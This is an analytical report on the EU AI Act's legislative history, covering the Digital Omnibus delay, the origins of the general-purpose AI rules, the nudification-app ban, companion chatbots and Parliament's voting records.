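- **Access to documents.** An equality body that wants to see a company's documents under the Act now has to ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them if necessary. It keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the company directly.

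The change for machinery may not weaken the rules on human oversight. If the Commission copies them faithfully into its technical measure, a factory robot will need the same means of stopping it as before, under a different law. Otherwise, a requirement that Parliament first called for in 2020 will be lost. Parliament can object to the measure but cannot amend it.

### Was there a good case for delay?

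The official argument for the delay rests on missing standards. The Act says, for example, that a high-risk system must be accurate and that people must be able to oversee it effectively, but it does not say how accurate or by what means. European standards bodies were supposed to fill in these details. A company that follows their standards can presume that it complies with the law. Without them, it has to guess, pay lawyers and perhaps redesign its product when the standard appears. The European Union text adds that delays in setting up national authorities and issuing guidance would have raised costs further, out of proportion to any benefit from keeping the original date.

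This argument is persuasive for the makers of AI systems. A small company that builds software for hospitals could have spent a large part of its budget on documents that turned out to be in the wrong form. Where an outside body has to check the system, one also has to be authorised to do so. Rules are unlikely to protect many people if nobody knows how to follow them and the authorities meant to supervise them do not yet exist.

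The argument for delay is much weaker for duties that do not depend on technical standards. Without such standards, a judge can still decide whether police may search last week's recordings for a suspect's face, and a welfare office can still describe whom its software might harm. The welfare office instead lacked a questionnaire that the Commission's own AI Office had to produce. Legislators could have let these duties start in 2026 and postponed the rest.

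One practical objection to splitting them is that the office has to base its FRIA partly on information from the provider about how the system works and where it fails, which providers do not yet have to supply. Early assessments would have had gaps, but the office could have filled them in later, since Article 27 already requires it to update outdated information. The objection does not apply to the police searches, where the person deciding needs to know about the case more than about the software.

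The delay is also awkward because the institutions behind it included those responsible for the missing pieces. National governments appointed authorities late and then voted in the Council for more time, while the Commission, which was late with guidance, proposed the delay. People who apply for jobs, loans or benefits did not cause the problem, but they will go without the protection for another 16 months.

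The new dates are fixed in law, which makes them firmer than under the Commission's original plan, but another amendment could still change them. The recitals, which are not binding, say that the Commission "should ensure" that guidance and other support are ready in time. If the standards are late again in the autumn of 2027, companies will be able to repeat the arguments that succeeded in 2026, and they will know that the EU can change the date in about eight months.

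## Did the rules on general-purpose and generative AI begin in early resolutions?

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI probably did not begin in a parliamentary resolution. They first appeared in drafts that governments discussed in the Council in 2022, and Parliament and the Council both expanded them in 2023. Companies have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the fundamental rights assessments that Parliament requested in 2021 will not start until December 2027.

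A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The models behind chatbots are the best-known examples. The Act's rules on general-purpose AI cover the most capable models, so they are its most important rules for people who worry that AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe.

### Superintelligence in Parliament's texts

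Parliament touched on the subject in February 2017, when Members accepted "a possibility that in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity" in recital P of the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (European Parliament, 2017). In an earlier version of the report (European Parliament, 2017), the drafters wrote that this might happen "within the space of a few decades" and that, without preparation, it could threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation and "ensure the survival of the species". Parltrack lists a committee amendment from October 2016 that would have moved the danger to "some future point". The adopted recital does not mention the danger.

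The resolution did contain some related requests. Members considered it essential that humans keep control of intelligent machines "at all times", and they called for research into the long-term risks of AI. They also asked the Commission to consider an EU agency for robotics and AI, staffed partly with outside experts. The proposed agency resembles the AI Office, which now supervises general-purpose models. But when the Council discussed the Office in 2023, it justified central supervision by the complexity of the new models, which did not exist in 2017.

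By 2022, Parliament sounded less worried. A special committee had prepared a broad report on AI, again with Axel Voss as rapporteur. Parliament adopted the resolution on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. Paragraph 16 of the committee's text, the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), states that many fears about AI rest on "hypothetical concepts" such as general AI and artificial superintelligence, and that there are doubts whether anyone can ever build such "speculative AI". Members wanted legislators to address harm that AI had demonstrably caused, such as racial and sex discrimination.

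Those priorities were defensible, but the committee's description of the technology was soon out of date. In paragraph 15, it wrote that AI could only do well-specified tasks in narrow fields, such as chess and image recognition. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than seven months after the vote.

### From exemption to obligation

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. It classified systems mainly by their intended purpose, and a model that can write poems, summarise contracts and rank job applicants has no single purpose.

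The Council first moved to confirm the gap. In November 2021, Slovenia proposed a new Article 52a under which selling a general-purpose system would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). France took over the Council's chair in January 2022. Its text, described in Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), deleted Slovenia's article and imposed some duties on general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses. Government officials discussed the French text on 17 May 2022, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports.

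The French text was circulating by 13 May, ten days after Parliament adopted the special committee's resolution. Drafting usually takes longer, and the resolution described AI as a set of narrow tools, which gave France little reason to regulate general-purpose systems.

France gave a different reason, "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". The value chain is the series of companies that contribute to one product. For example, a small firm might build recruitment software on a large company's model. Under the Commission's proposal, the small firm would have to show that its software met the high-risk rules, although only the large company knew how it had trained the model. The French text required the large company to cooperate. This was a practical problem of commercial law, and the case for solving it did not depend on a belief in superintelligence.

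The Council kept these rules as Article 4b in its general approach of 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had come out six days earlier, so its release cannot explain why general-purpose AI entered the Act, though it probably explains much of what happened next. In its negotiating position of June 2023, Parliament added Article 28b, which set requirements for "foundation models", the term then common for general-purpose models. The Council had left the Commission to adjust the details later, but Parliament wrote its requirements into the law itself and applied them to models even before they were built into products.

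### Six weeks of bargaining over the most capable models

In October 2023, Spain, then chairing the Council of the European Union, outlined a compromise in the Council's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). All foundation models would have transparency duties, and "very capable" ones would have more. Spain defined these as models more advanced than any then available, with abilities that "may not yet be fully understood". It mentioned possible "systemic risk", such as a danger to life or public health at large, or harm to democracy through mass disinformation. These risks are much closer to AI safety researchers' concerns than France's reason for its draft was.

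France, Germany and Italy did not support Spain's approach, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. They preferred companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. On 28 November, Spain sent the governments a weaker draft in a second note, also titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023). In it, Spain assured them that the draft contained "only very limited obligations" and took account of their latest comments, so the three governments' opposition may well explain some of the cuts.

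| | Outline, 17 October 2023 | Draft, 28 November 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with extra duties | Those beyond the state of the art, with computing power as a guide | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with 10,000 business users | Those with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Testing | Regular attacks by outside experts to find weaknesses | Evaluation by the provider | Evaluation by the provider, including simulated attacks |
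| Outside checks | Regular checks by independent auditors | None among the provider's duties | AI Office may test a model or appoint experts to do so |
| Systemic risks | Provider assesses and reduces them | Provider assesses and reduces them | Provider assesses and reduces them |

An operation here is one calculation made while training the model. A common rough estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^25 operations. The AI Act presumes that a model just above this level poses a systemic risk. The November draft would have presumed this only if the model had used ten times as much computing or had enough business users.

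The final law is therefore stricter than Spain's November draft on the threshold and the simulated attacks, though it did not restore compulsory outside testing. The pressure for these changes most likely came from Parliament, which had wanted firm rules in the law itself, but the notes predate the last round of talks, so they don't show whether it did.

Parliament's negotiators had no earlier resolution on general-purpose models to build on, but a law was already pending, the Council could not ignore their mandate, and every minister had heard of the technology by then.

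The fear that Parliament removed from its robotics resolution in 2017 also appears in the Act. Recital 110 lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, including chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It mentions no resolution as a source. The recital creates no duty, but it can guide the interpretation of "systemic risk".

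### Where researchers left a trace

The computing threshold is the clearest link between research and the text. In its October outline, Spain explained that nobody could yet reliably measure the abilities of the most advanced models, and that "researchers have identified proxies such as the amount of compute used for the training". Spain called this work "very recent". Governments needed a cutoff, and researchers had supplied a measure that companies could calculate before releasing a model.

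Spain did not name the researchers, who could have worked at universities, AI companies or safety organisations. The outline therefore shows that an idea from research entered the law, but not that any particular group's lobbying put it there.

Spain suggested letting the AI Office classify a model below the threshold as very capable if the scientific community raised concerns. The Act gave the role of raising concerns to a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Office formal alerts.

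People concerned about the long-term risks of AI were following the Council's drafts by the time of the Slovenian text. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the new article the most important change for "longtermists", who give great weight to the distant future. Its writer was excited that "for the first time ever regulating general AI is on the table", even though Slovenia's article largely exempted it. The discussion took place six months before France reversed the exemption, early enough for interested groups to contact governments, but it doesn't show that they changed the French text. France had a sufficient commercial reason to act, so safety arguments may have helped without being necessary.

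The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission has approved a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply, and major AI developers have signed it. In its November 2025 resolution on protecting minors, Parliament praised the code, which already existed, as a "cornerstone" of the Act's rules on systemic risk.

### How a ban on nudification apps became law in a year

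Nudification apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image. For these apps, a resolution did come before the law. In paragraph 73 of the European Parliament's *Protection of minors online*, adopted on 26 November 2025, Members called the apps a "significant threat" and asked the Commission to "urgently address the ethical and legal challenges" they posed. An EU ban was in force twelve months later.

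Members had not asked for one. Paragraph 73 leaves the choice of remedy to the Commission, and most of the resolution's 83 paragraphs cover other subjects, such as social media, video games and age checks. The resolution passed by 483 votes to 92, with 86 abstentions, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report* (2025), but the European Parliament's own summary gives 82 votes against.

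The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed a week before the vote, did not include a ban on such apps. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to generate and publish vast numbers of sexualised images from photographs of clothed people, according to The Star's *EU moves to ban AI that creates nonconsensual sexual images* (2026). The Commission opened an investigation of X the same month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

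Even then, Members disagreed about whether the AI Act should explicitly ban such tools, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. The November resolution's large majority had evidently not settled the question. On 11 March, lawmakers reached a deal that included a ban. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) attributes it to the scandal, anger among regulators and a coalition of 57 Members.

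On 13 March, before Parliament's plenary had voted on its mandate, the governments' ambassadors agreed on their own, which contained a similar ban. By 17 April, both sides had agreed that the ban should cover sexual deepfakes of real people and child sexual abuse material, according to the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). They also agreed to word it narrowly so that it would not apply to harmless systems.

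Several groups have claimed credit for the ban. The Greens/EFA group points to its own amendment. The European Parliament reports that Michael McNamara, one of its two lead negotiators, said he was "proud that this Parliament fought for the ban". The Council's chair thought the compromise reflected "the original Council text" well. These claims are compatible, since both institutions wanted the ban before they started negotiating. None of the three credits the November resolution.

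The scandal explains why so many politicians wanted to act at once. The speed also depended on the Omnibus, which Parliament and the Council were already considering and needed to finish before August. Without it, the ban would have required a separate Commission proposal and probably years of work. For comparison, the ban on social scoring took more than five years from the expert group's recommendation to its first day in force.

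The ban may have helped the Omnibus in return. When the committees voted in March, McNamara welcomed a compromise that included the ban and had majority support, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Members who disliked postponing the high-risk duties could at least tell voters that the same law protected people from a new form of abuse.

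The resolution probably made little difference to the outcome, though it may have had some influence. It mentioned the apps about six weeks before the scandal, so some Members and their staff already knew about the problem. But the Commission had already asked Google and Apple in October 2025, a month before the vote, how they kept such apps away from children in their stores. Even if Parliament had never adopted paragraph 73, the Grok images would still have caused an outcry while the Omnibus was open to amendment.

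The European Commission's formal reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution of 26 November 2025* (2026), came in May 2026, more than two months after the three-month deadline. The Commission concluded that the AI Act's existing bans on manipulative AI and on exploiting vulnerable people did not cover these images. Banning the tools themselves under the Act therefore required a new prohibition. But Parliament and the Council had agreed on one weeks earlier, so the reply could not have prompted their agreement.

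Jarovsky (2026) quotes the new clauses in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. They forbid selling or using AI that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the rules risk the Act's highest fines.

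Under the grades used for earlier demands, paragraph 73 counts as kept, although Parliament got a stronger measure than it requested. The grade does not measure whether the ban works. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but many of these sites are easy to move or rename, and fines do not deter companies that the authorities cannot find.

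### A date for marking AI images

Another rule on generative AI took effect on the same day, 2 December 2026. It requires providers of systems that were on the market before August to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. Spain's October 2023 outline included this idea and cited the effect of AI-generated content on "the information ecosystem".

In the Omnibus, the Commission proposed giving these providers until 2 February 2027, and the Council agreed. Parliament wanted 2 November 2026. The final date is 2 December 2026, two months earlier than the Council's. Parliament gained this by amending the Omnibus, which let it bargain over the date, while a resolution could only have asked the Commission to move faster.

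### Companion chatbots

The November 2025 resolution also contains demands about AI companions, which are chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. No scandal on the scale of Grok's and no nearly finished amending law supported these demands, so they are a better test of what a resolution can achieve alone.

In paragraph 28, Parliament called for a minimum age of 16, unless parents agree otherwise, for social media, video platforms and AI companions that present risks to minors. In paragraph 77, it wanted the Commission to consider more safeguards for children's chatbots and a ban on "human-like features", so that the chatbots would not nudge children into buying things. Parliament also wanted children to be able to end a conversation easily.

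So far, the Commission has mostly pointed to existing measures. Its non-binding guidelines for online platforms recommend warning children that talking to AI is different from talking to a person, and that the AI may be wrong. The AI Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. Both measures inform the child, but neither stops a companion chatbot from flirting, flattering or asking the child to stay longer. Parliament demanded a ban on human-like features, but for now there is only a weaker duty, which legislators had adopted before Parliament voted.

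That could change with the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that the Commission planned to propose in the last quarter of 2026. Christel Schaldemose, the Danish Social Democrat who was the resolution's rapporteur, wanted it to guide this law. The Commission's list of subjects doesn't name companion apps, but it includes addictive design and personalisation that exploits consumers' weaknesses, which could cover many of them. If the proposal leaves companion apps out, Parliament can add them by amendment, as it did with foundation models in 2023.

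### Work and copyright

Parliament's recent resolutions on copyright and on algorithmic management (the use of software to direct and assess workers) are also new tests of whether non-binding positions become law. EU laws usually take longer to pass than the time that has elapsed since those votes, so the absence of a new law would not yet mean that the demands had failed.

Unlike most demands in earlier resolutions, the copyright demands concern a subject that the AI Act already partly covers. Developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for authors who have refused to let AI companies use their work. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data. Parliament used the same phrase in its 2023 negotiating position but demanded a summary only of copyrighted training data. Spain included the broader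 duty in its November draft.

A later resolution that asks for such a summary would therefore match the law without having influenced it. A demand that developers pay authors or list every work they used would go beyond the Act and much better indicate whether the resolution had any effect.

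## Did large majorities protect a demand?

Large majorities did not reliably protect a demand. In 2020, Parliament voted 626 to 25 to ask for strict liability for AI operators, but the EU never adopted it. The ban on live remote biometric identification partly survived, although about two in five voting Members opposed Parliament's version. These votes are not directly comparable, because the first was on a whole resolution and the second was on one clause.

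### The counts

Published figures for some of these votes differ. *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* (Rogal, 2021) gives the majority for the policing resolution as 71, but 377 votes to 248 is a majority of 129. Parliament's press release on the May 2023 committee vote gives 84 Members in favour, while *Results of roll-call votes* (European Parliament, 2023) lists 83 names.

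The counts below therefore come from official sources, such as the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The exception is the count for the third resolution of October 2020, on intellectual property and AI, which comes from AI Business' *European Parliament votes in favor of legal ethics and liability framework*. The last column gives votes in favour as a share of all votes for or against.

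| Date | Text | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2020 | Resolution on AI ethics | 559 | 44 | 88 | 93% |
| 20 October 2020 | Resolution on liability | 626 | 25 | 40 | 96% |
| 20 October 2020 | Resolution on intellectual property | 612 | 66 | 12 | 90% |
| January 2021 | Resolution on AI and international law | 364 | 274 | 52 | 57% |
| 6 October 2021 | Resolution on policing and criminal justice | 377 | 248 | 62 | 60% |
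| 3 May 2022 | Resolution on AI in a digital age | 495 | 34 | 102 | 94% |
| 14 June 2023 | Negotiating position on the AI Act | 499 | 28 | 93 | 95% |
| 13 March 2024 | AI Act | 523 | 46 | 49 | 92% |

### Voting for the package

In a final vote, Members accept or reject a whole text. A Member who likes nine paragraphs and hates the tenth has to decide which matters more, and the vote count doesn't show the reason for that decision.

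The vote on a whole resolution can be a misleading measure of support for one demand in it. The January 2021 resolution covered civil and military uses of AI and called for a ban on "highly intrusive social scoring applications" by public authorities. *Artificial intelligence*, a page on HowTheyVote.eu, which compiles Parliament's roll calls, shows that the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) voted for the resolution by 176 to 1. The Socialists and Democrats (S&D) voted against it by 132 to 10, and no member of the Greens or The Left voted for it. The policing resolution, which Parliament adopted in October 2021, also backed a ban on social scoring, but the S&D and the Greens voted for it and nearly all of the EPP voted against.

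Left and right swapped sides between the two votes, which were nine months apart. It is far more likely that they were voting on other parts of the two texts than that both had changed their positions on social scoring.

### Three amendments in 2021

Votes on amendments say more, because they can isolate a clause. Parliament takes them before the final vote, and in a roll-call vote it records how each Member voted. For the policing resolution, Parltrack lists roll calls on amendments to paragraphs 24, 27 and 31. All three amendments came from the EPP, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police*:

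- **Paragraph 24, on predictive policing.** The EPP wanted to replace Parliament's opposition with advice to use such systems with "the utmost caution" and with safeguards against bias.
- **Paragraph 27, on facial recognition.** The EPP wanted better technical standards and more democratic oversight instead of a moratorium.
- **Paragraph 31, on biometric mass surveillance.** The EPP wanted to allow it where "strictly necessary for very specific objectives", with a judge's prior authorisation and limits on place and time.

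Parliament rejected the amendments on 5 October. Patrick Breyer's *Historic moment* gives the count on paragraph 31 as 259 for the amendment and 403 against, with 30 abstentions. Breyer, who was campaigning for the ban, correctly describes the amendment as an attempt to remove it, but the EPP also proposed replacing it with a ban with exceptions. The 403 members who voted against the amendment were therefore rejecting that replacement as well as the removal of the ban.

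Paragraph 31 had more support than the resolution that contained it. Of the 403 Members who voted to keep the paragraph, at least 26 did not vote for the final text.

The amendment, defeated by 144 votes, is also closer to the AI Act's rules on live RBI than the paragraph Parliament kept, because the Act attaches similar conditions to police use. The EPP may not have influenced this, since the Commission's proposal of April 2021 already worked in much the same way.

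### What were the 335 voting for?

In June 2023, the EPP tried again to allow exceptions for police, this time in Parliament's negotiating position. The Euronews article *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso) reports 335 votes in favour of going ahead with the ban and 235 against. The same sentence mentions the defeat of an EPP amendment, so it is unclear which vote the figures describe.

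The figures most likely come from a vote on the committees' own text. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists a roll call on amendments 220 to 223, which the two committees had drafted to Article 5(1)(d), the clause on live RBI in the Commission's proposal. A vote in favour was a vote for the ban without exceptions. If the figures belonged to the EPP's amendment, the 335 should have been recorded as votes against.

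The match isn't certain, but the 335 wanted a complete ban either way. Rejecting the committees' amendments would have restored the Commission's three exceptions, and the EPP's amendment would have allowed live RBI for nearly the same purposes.

The second count is easier to match to an amendment. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso report 233 votes in favour and 327 against an EPP recital that would have said the benefits of live biometrics could outweigh the risks in extraordinary circumstances. This was almost certainly amendment 800, which would have added a recital after recital 18 of the Commission's proposal, where live RBI was discussed.

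The share of Members who backed a ban was almost the same in both years, 61% in 2021 and 59% in 2023, leaving out abstentions. The motions were not identical, so the small drop means little. Meanwhile, the share in favour of the whole text rose from 60% to 95%. At least 164 of the 499 Members who approved the negotiating position had not voted to keep its ban on live RBI. A Council official who looked only at the final count would have greatly overestimated Parliament's support for that ban.

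Most of the 164 were probably from the EPP. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*, Brando Benifei, one of the two lead Members, said after the vote that a very large majority of the EPP had supported the report. He also accused the EPP of breaking the compromise the groups had reached in committee.

### Which groups held firm?

The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order, and leaves out Members who belonged to no group. The figures for May 2023 come from the two committees' vote on the negotiating position, which already included the complete ban on live RBI.

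| Group | Policing resolution, October 2021 | Committees, May 2023 | AI Act, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | Against, with seven exceptions | 26–2–1 | 153–1–4 |
| S&D (centre-left) | All for | 23–0–0 | 129–0–1 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | All for | 14–0–3 | 80–2–7 |
| Greens/EFA | All for | 11–0–0 | 58–6–0 |
| The Left | Not reported | 0–4–2 | 4–21–4 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | Not reported | 3–1–1 | 38–8–13 |
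| Identity and Democracy (far right) | Not reported | 4–0–5 | 41–1–11 |

The S&D, Renew and the Greens voted for all three texts, even though the 2021 and 2023 texts called for strict limits on biometrics and the 2024 law made exceptions for police.

Some of this support had always been conditional. Rogal reports that Renew voted unanimously for the policing resolution, but Dragoş Tudorache, later one of the lead Members on the AI Act, argued in the debate for investing in the technology "until it is good enough to serve our values" (quoted in Mangin, *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*). A ban is easier to trade away if the objection is that the technology doesn't work well enough yet.

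The EPP was the most consistent on the substance. It wanted exceptions for police in 2021, asked for them again in 2023 and voted almost unanimously for a law that included them. Its three dissenters in committee show that live remote biometric identification (RBI) was not the only issue. Two of them voted against, including Arba Kokalari, who later led the Digital Omnibus talks for Parliament.

Twenty-one of The Left's 29 voting Members rejected the Act, but this doesn't show that they were standing by the ban. None of the group's six committee members had supported the May 2023 text, even though it contained the ban, so they must have had other objections. A few individual votes look more like protests. Abir Al-Sahlani, a Swedish liberal, voted for the committee text in 2023 and against the law in 2024, though the roll call doesn't record her reasons.

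The June 2023 majority for a complete ban had enough votes to block a law with exceptions. According to the European Parliament's roll call, the S&D, Renew and the Greens cast 267 of the 523 votes in favour of the Act. If those Members had voted against it, the Act would have failed by 256 to 313. But they wanted the law more than they wanted a complete ban, and rejecting it would have put at risk everything else they had won, from the ban on face scraping to the rules on general-purpose models, with European elections three months away.

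### Margins and outcomes

The resolutions of October 2020 offer the cleanest test of whether margins matter, because each contained demands that later fared differently.

| Demand | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for operators of high-risk AI (2020) | 626–25, whole text | Dropped |
| Product liability rules fit for software (2020) | Same vote | Kept |
| Official compliance check and ethics certificate (2020) | 559–44, whole text | Replaced: mostly self-assessment |
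| Whistleblower protection (2020) | Same vote | Kept |
| Ban on mass scoring of people (2021) | 377–248, whole text | Narrowed |
| Ban on biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance (2021) | 403–259, this clause | Narrowed |
| Ban on live RBI for every user and purpose (2023) | 335–235, this clause | Narrowed |
| Action on nudification apps (2025) | 483–92, whole text | Kept |

The same 626 Members voted for strict liability and for new product liability rules, but only one of these demands became law, so the size of the majority can't explain the difference. The same is true of the ethics certificate and whistleblower protection. Something else must have affected the outcome, such as what the Commission was already planning or how much a demand would cost companies.

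A huge majority does not guarantee that a demand survives, as strict liability shows, and part of a contested clause can still reach the law. The table can't show whether an extra hundred votes would improve a demand's chances. It has only eight demands, and some of them share a vote, so they aren't all independent cases. The grades are also rough, since "narrowed" covers both a slightly weaker ban and one with large gaps.

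The demands with their own vote counts are also skewed towards controversial ones, because groups ask for separate votes on the clauses they care about most. Both clause counts in the table concern biometrics. Nobody knows how many Members would have supported strict liability for AI operators in a separate vote, particularly if it had been about to become law.

The time between a vote and the final decision may matter more than the size of the majority. The Parliament that voted for the complete ban on live RBI in June 2023 also negotiated the AI Act, and its negotiators needed a text that the same Members would accept. The 626 votes for strict liability came from a Parliament whose term ended in 2024. When the Commission withdrew its weaker proposal in 2025, a new Parliament was in office, and it had no commitment to the earlier resolution.

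### Is the Council a better guide?

Parliament approved all its demands for the AI Act talks in the same final vote, 499 to 28, so that margin can't be used to predict which of them would survive into the law. The Council's attitude did vary from one demand to another.

| Parliament's demand, June 2023 | Council before the final deal | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring ban that covers companies | In its own mandate | Included |
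| Ban on untargeted scraping of faces | Open to it | Included |
| Ban on emotion recognition by police, at borders, at work and in education | Possible compromise limited to work and education | Work and education only |
| Live RBI ban without exceptions | Wanted exceptions | Ban with exceptions |
| Judge's authorisation for police searches of recordings | Offered notification only | Authorisation by a judge or administrative authority |
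| Ban on predicting who will commit a crime | Initially wanted lighter rules than the Commission | Narrow ban |

The Council's position predicts the first four results well, so it is much more useful to a forecaster than the final vote. But it would have led a forecaster to underestimate Parliament in the last two cases, police searches of recordings and crime prediction, where Parliament got more than the governments had offered or first wanted.

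This comparison somewhat favours the Council. Its openness on face scraping and emotion recognition appears in a note from October 2023, four months into the talks, when governments already knew what Parliament was pressing for. A forecast from the Council's general approach of December 2022 would have been a harder test. The Council also changed its offers during the talks, so its position was partly a response to Parliament.

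The Commission's sympathy with the losing side in Parliament would have been a useful clue for a forecaster in October 2021. In the debate on the policing resolution, Home Affairs Commissioner Ylva Johansson called AI "a necessary tool" for law enforcement, and Rogal thought her position was closer to the EPP's than to the majority's. The governments soon took a position similar to hers in the Council.

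The Council's position does little to help predict the fate of demands that never reach serious negotiations. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive before the Council had taken a position on it. The Commission's growing preference for fewer rules was a better guide to that outcome.

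## Did the resolutions cause the law?

There is little evidence that Parliament's resolutions caused the AI Act or determined much of its wording. The Commission had promised a law before Parliament sent its draft in 2020, and most of the demands that survived had other supporters, some of whom had backed them before Parliament did. The resolutions may have mattered more inside Parliament, by helping Members decide what they wanted before they negotiated in 2023, but the same Members might have reached that position anyway.

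A resolution caused a rule if, without it, the rule would have been missing or different. Nobody can observe how the AI Act would have turned out without the October 2021 vote, so any answer depends on indirect evidence. Political scientists look for patterns across hundreds of resolutions, but for a single law the useful evidence is the order of events, details that only Parliament had asked for, and who else wanted the same thing.

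### What research on other resolutions has found

Kreppel, in *European Parliament Resolutions*, studied all of Parliament's own-initiative reports (INIs) and legislative initiative reports (INLs) from 1997 to 2015. She concluded that Parliament has a significant effect on the EU's legislative agenda, greater than the effect many national parliaments that can introduce bills have on their own agendas. The national parliaments in her comparison have little freedom to decide what becomes law, which makes this result less surprising.

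Kreppel and Webb (2020), in *The Agenda Setting Influence of European Parliament Own Initiative Resolutions*, distinguished two kinds of influence, getting a subject onto the Commission's agenda and shaping the content of a proposal. They separated both from cases in which the Commission mentions a resolution only to signal support for its own plans. Using resolutions from 2000 to 2017, they found that Parliament sometimes set the agenda.

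*The European Parliament's role as an informal EU agenda setter* (Webb and Kreppel, 2021) examined every substantive reference to an own-initiative report over the same years, in both the Commission's proposals and the policy papers that precede them. It found that salience (how prominent a subject is) and links between the institutions explained which reports had influence better than ideology did.

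Salience also affects whether Parliament adopts a resolution at all. *How the European Parliament Chooses Its Battles* (Bardou and Delreux, 2025) covers 344 international agreements that the EU concluded between December 2009 and April 2023 and that Parliament could have vetoed. Parliament adopted resolutions on 84 of them (24%). For about half of those 84 agreements, it adopted at least one resolution before the negotiators finished the text.

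The researchers measured salience by checking whether the news site Euractiv had written about the negotiations. If it had, the odds of a resolution were 11.8 times as high, other things being equal, enough to raise a 10% chance to about 57%. The odds were 7.5 times as high if the agreement mentioned human rights, and 3.6 times as high if Parliament's trade committee was responsible. When an agreement both mentioned human rights and attracted press coverage, the combined effect was smaller than you would expect from these figures. Early coverage also made an early resolution more likely.

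These findings make it harder to interpret the references that Webb and Kreppel counted. A scandal could lead Parliament to adopt a resolution and the Commission to propose a law, and the Commission might then cite the resolution. That citation would count as a success for Parliament, even if the Commission had reacted only to the scandal.

Bardou and Delreux explain when Parliament adopts resolutions during treaty negotiations, but they don't test whether the resolutions work. They argue that the Commission has a reason to listen because Parliament can veto the finished agreement. Their data leave out negotiations that collapsed, such as those over the proposed trade deal with the United States, so they cannot show whether ignoring Parliament contributed to any failures. Parliament can only accept or reject a treaty, so a resolution is one of its few public ways to influence the text. The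 AI Act was an ordinary law that Parliament could amend directly, so it depended much less on resolutions.

### How often the Commission does what Parliament asks

Best and Ridley report figures from earlier studies. The count of INLs comes from Best, the other figures from Ridley.

| What the studies counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specific legislative requests that received a reply | January 2017 to May 2019 | 66% |
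| Promised actions that the Commission carried out | January 2017 to May 2019 | 56% |
| INLs that led to a proposal, at least to some extent | 2010 to 2019 | 8 of 26 |
| Legislative requests that the Commission fully implemented | 2009 to 2014 | One third |

Maurer and Wolf (2020) were more positive in a study for Parliament, based on its practice since 1993. They called own-initiative reports a "widely underestimated" tool and argued that Parliament can bring the Commission into line with its priorities by creating a cooperative environment. Members drew a more negative message from the study in a draft opinion available on Parltrack, citing it for the finding that only a third of Parliament's initiatives "can be considered successful".

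Ridley found no clear evidence that the Commission gives more weight to requests in INLs than to those in INIs, even though INLs have a basis in the Treaties and need more votes.

These success rates do not measure influence. They include requests for things the Commission was going to do anyway, and may miss ideas it adopted years later without mentioning Parliament. Ridley also cites research suggesting that only around 40% of adopted EU legislation reflects the priorities in the Commission's work programme and its President's annual speech, so even the Commission, which writes the proposals, is often acting on others' priorities.

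The European Parliament's research service has since tracked the follow-up to Parliament's requests from 2022 to 2024, including those in the May 2022 resolution on AI in a digital age. For own-initiative resolutions, its study sets each passage beside the Commission's reply and any later action, and classes the reply documents as specific, general or mixed. This is more useful than counting citations because a reader can follow a single request, but it still doesn't show why the Commission acted as it did.

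### Why a citation or a polite reply proves little

The Commission needs Parliament's votes, and it can cite a resolution without giving anything up. The statement in Recital 8 of the AI Act that Parliament requested the protection of ethical principles may be an example of the signalling that Kreppel and Webb describe. In the memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the Commission even listed a resolution on policing that Parliament had not yet adopted.

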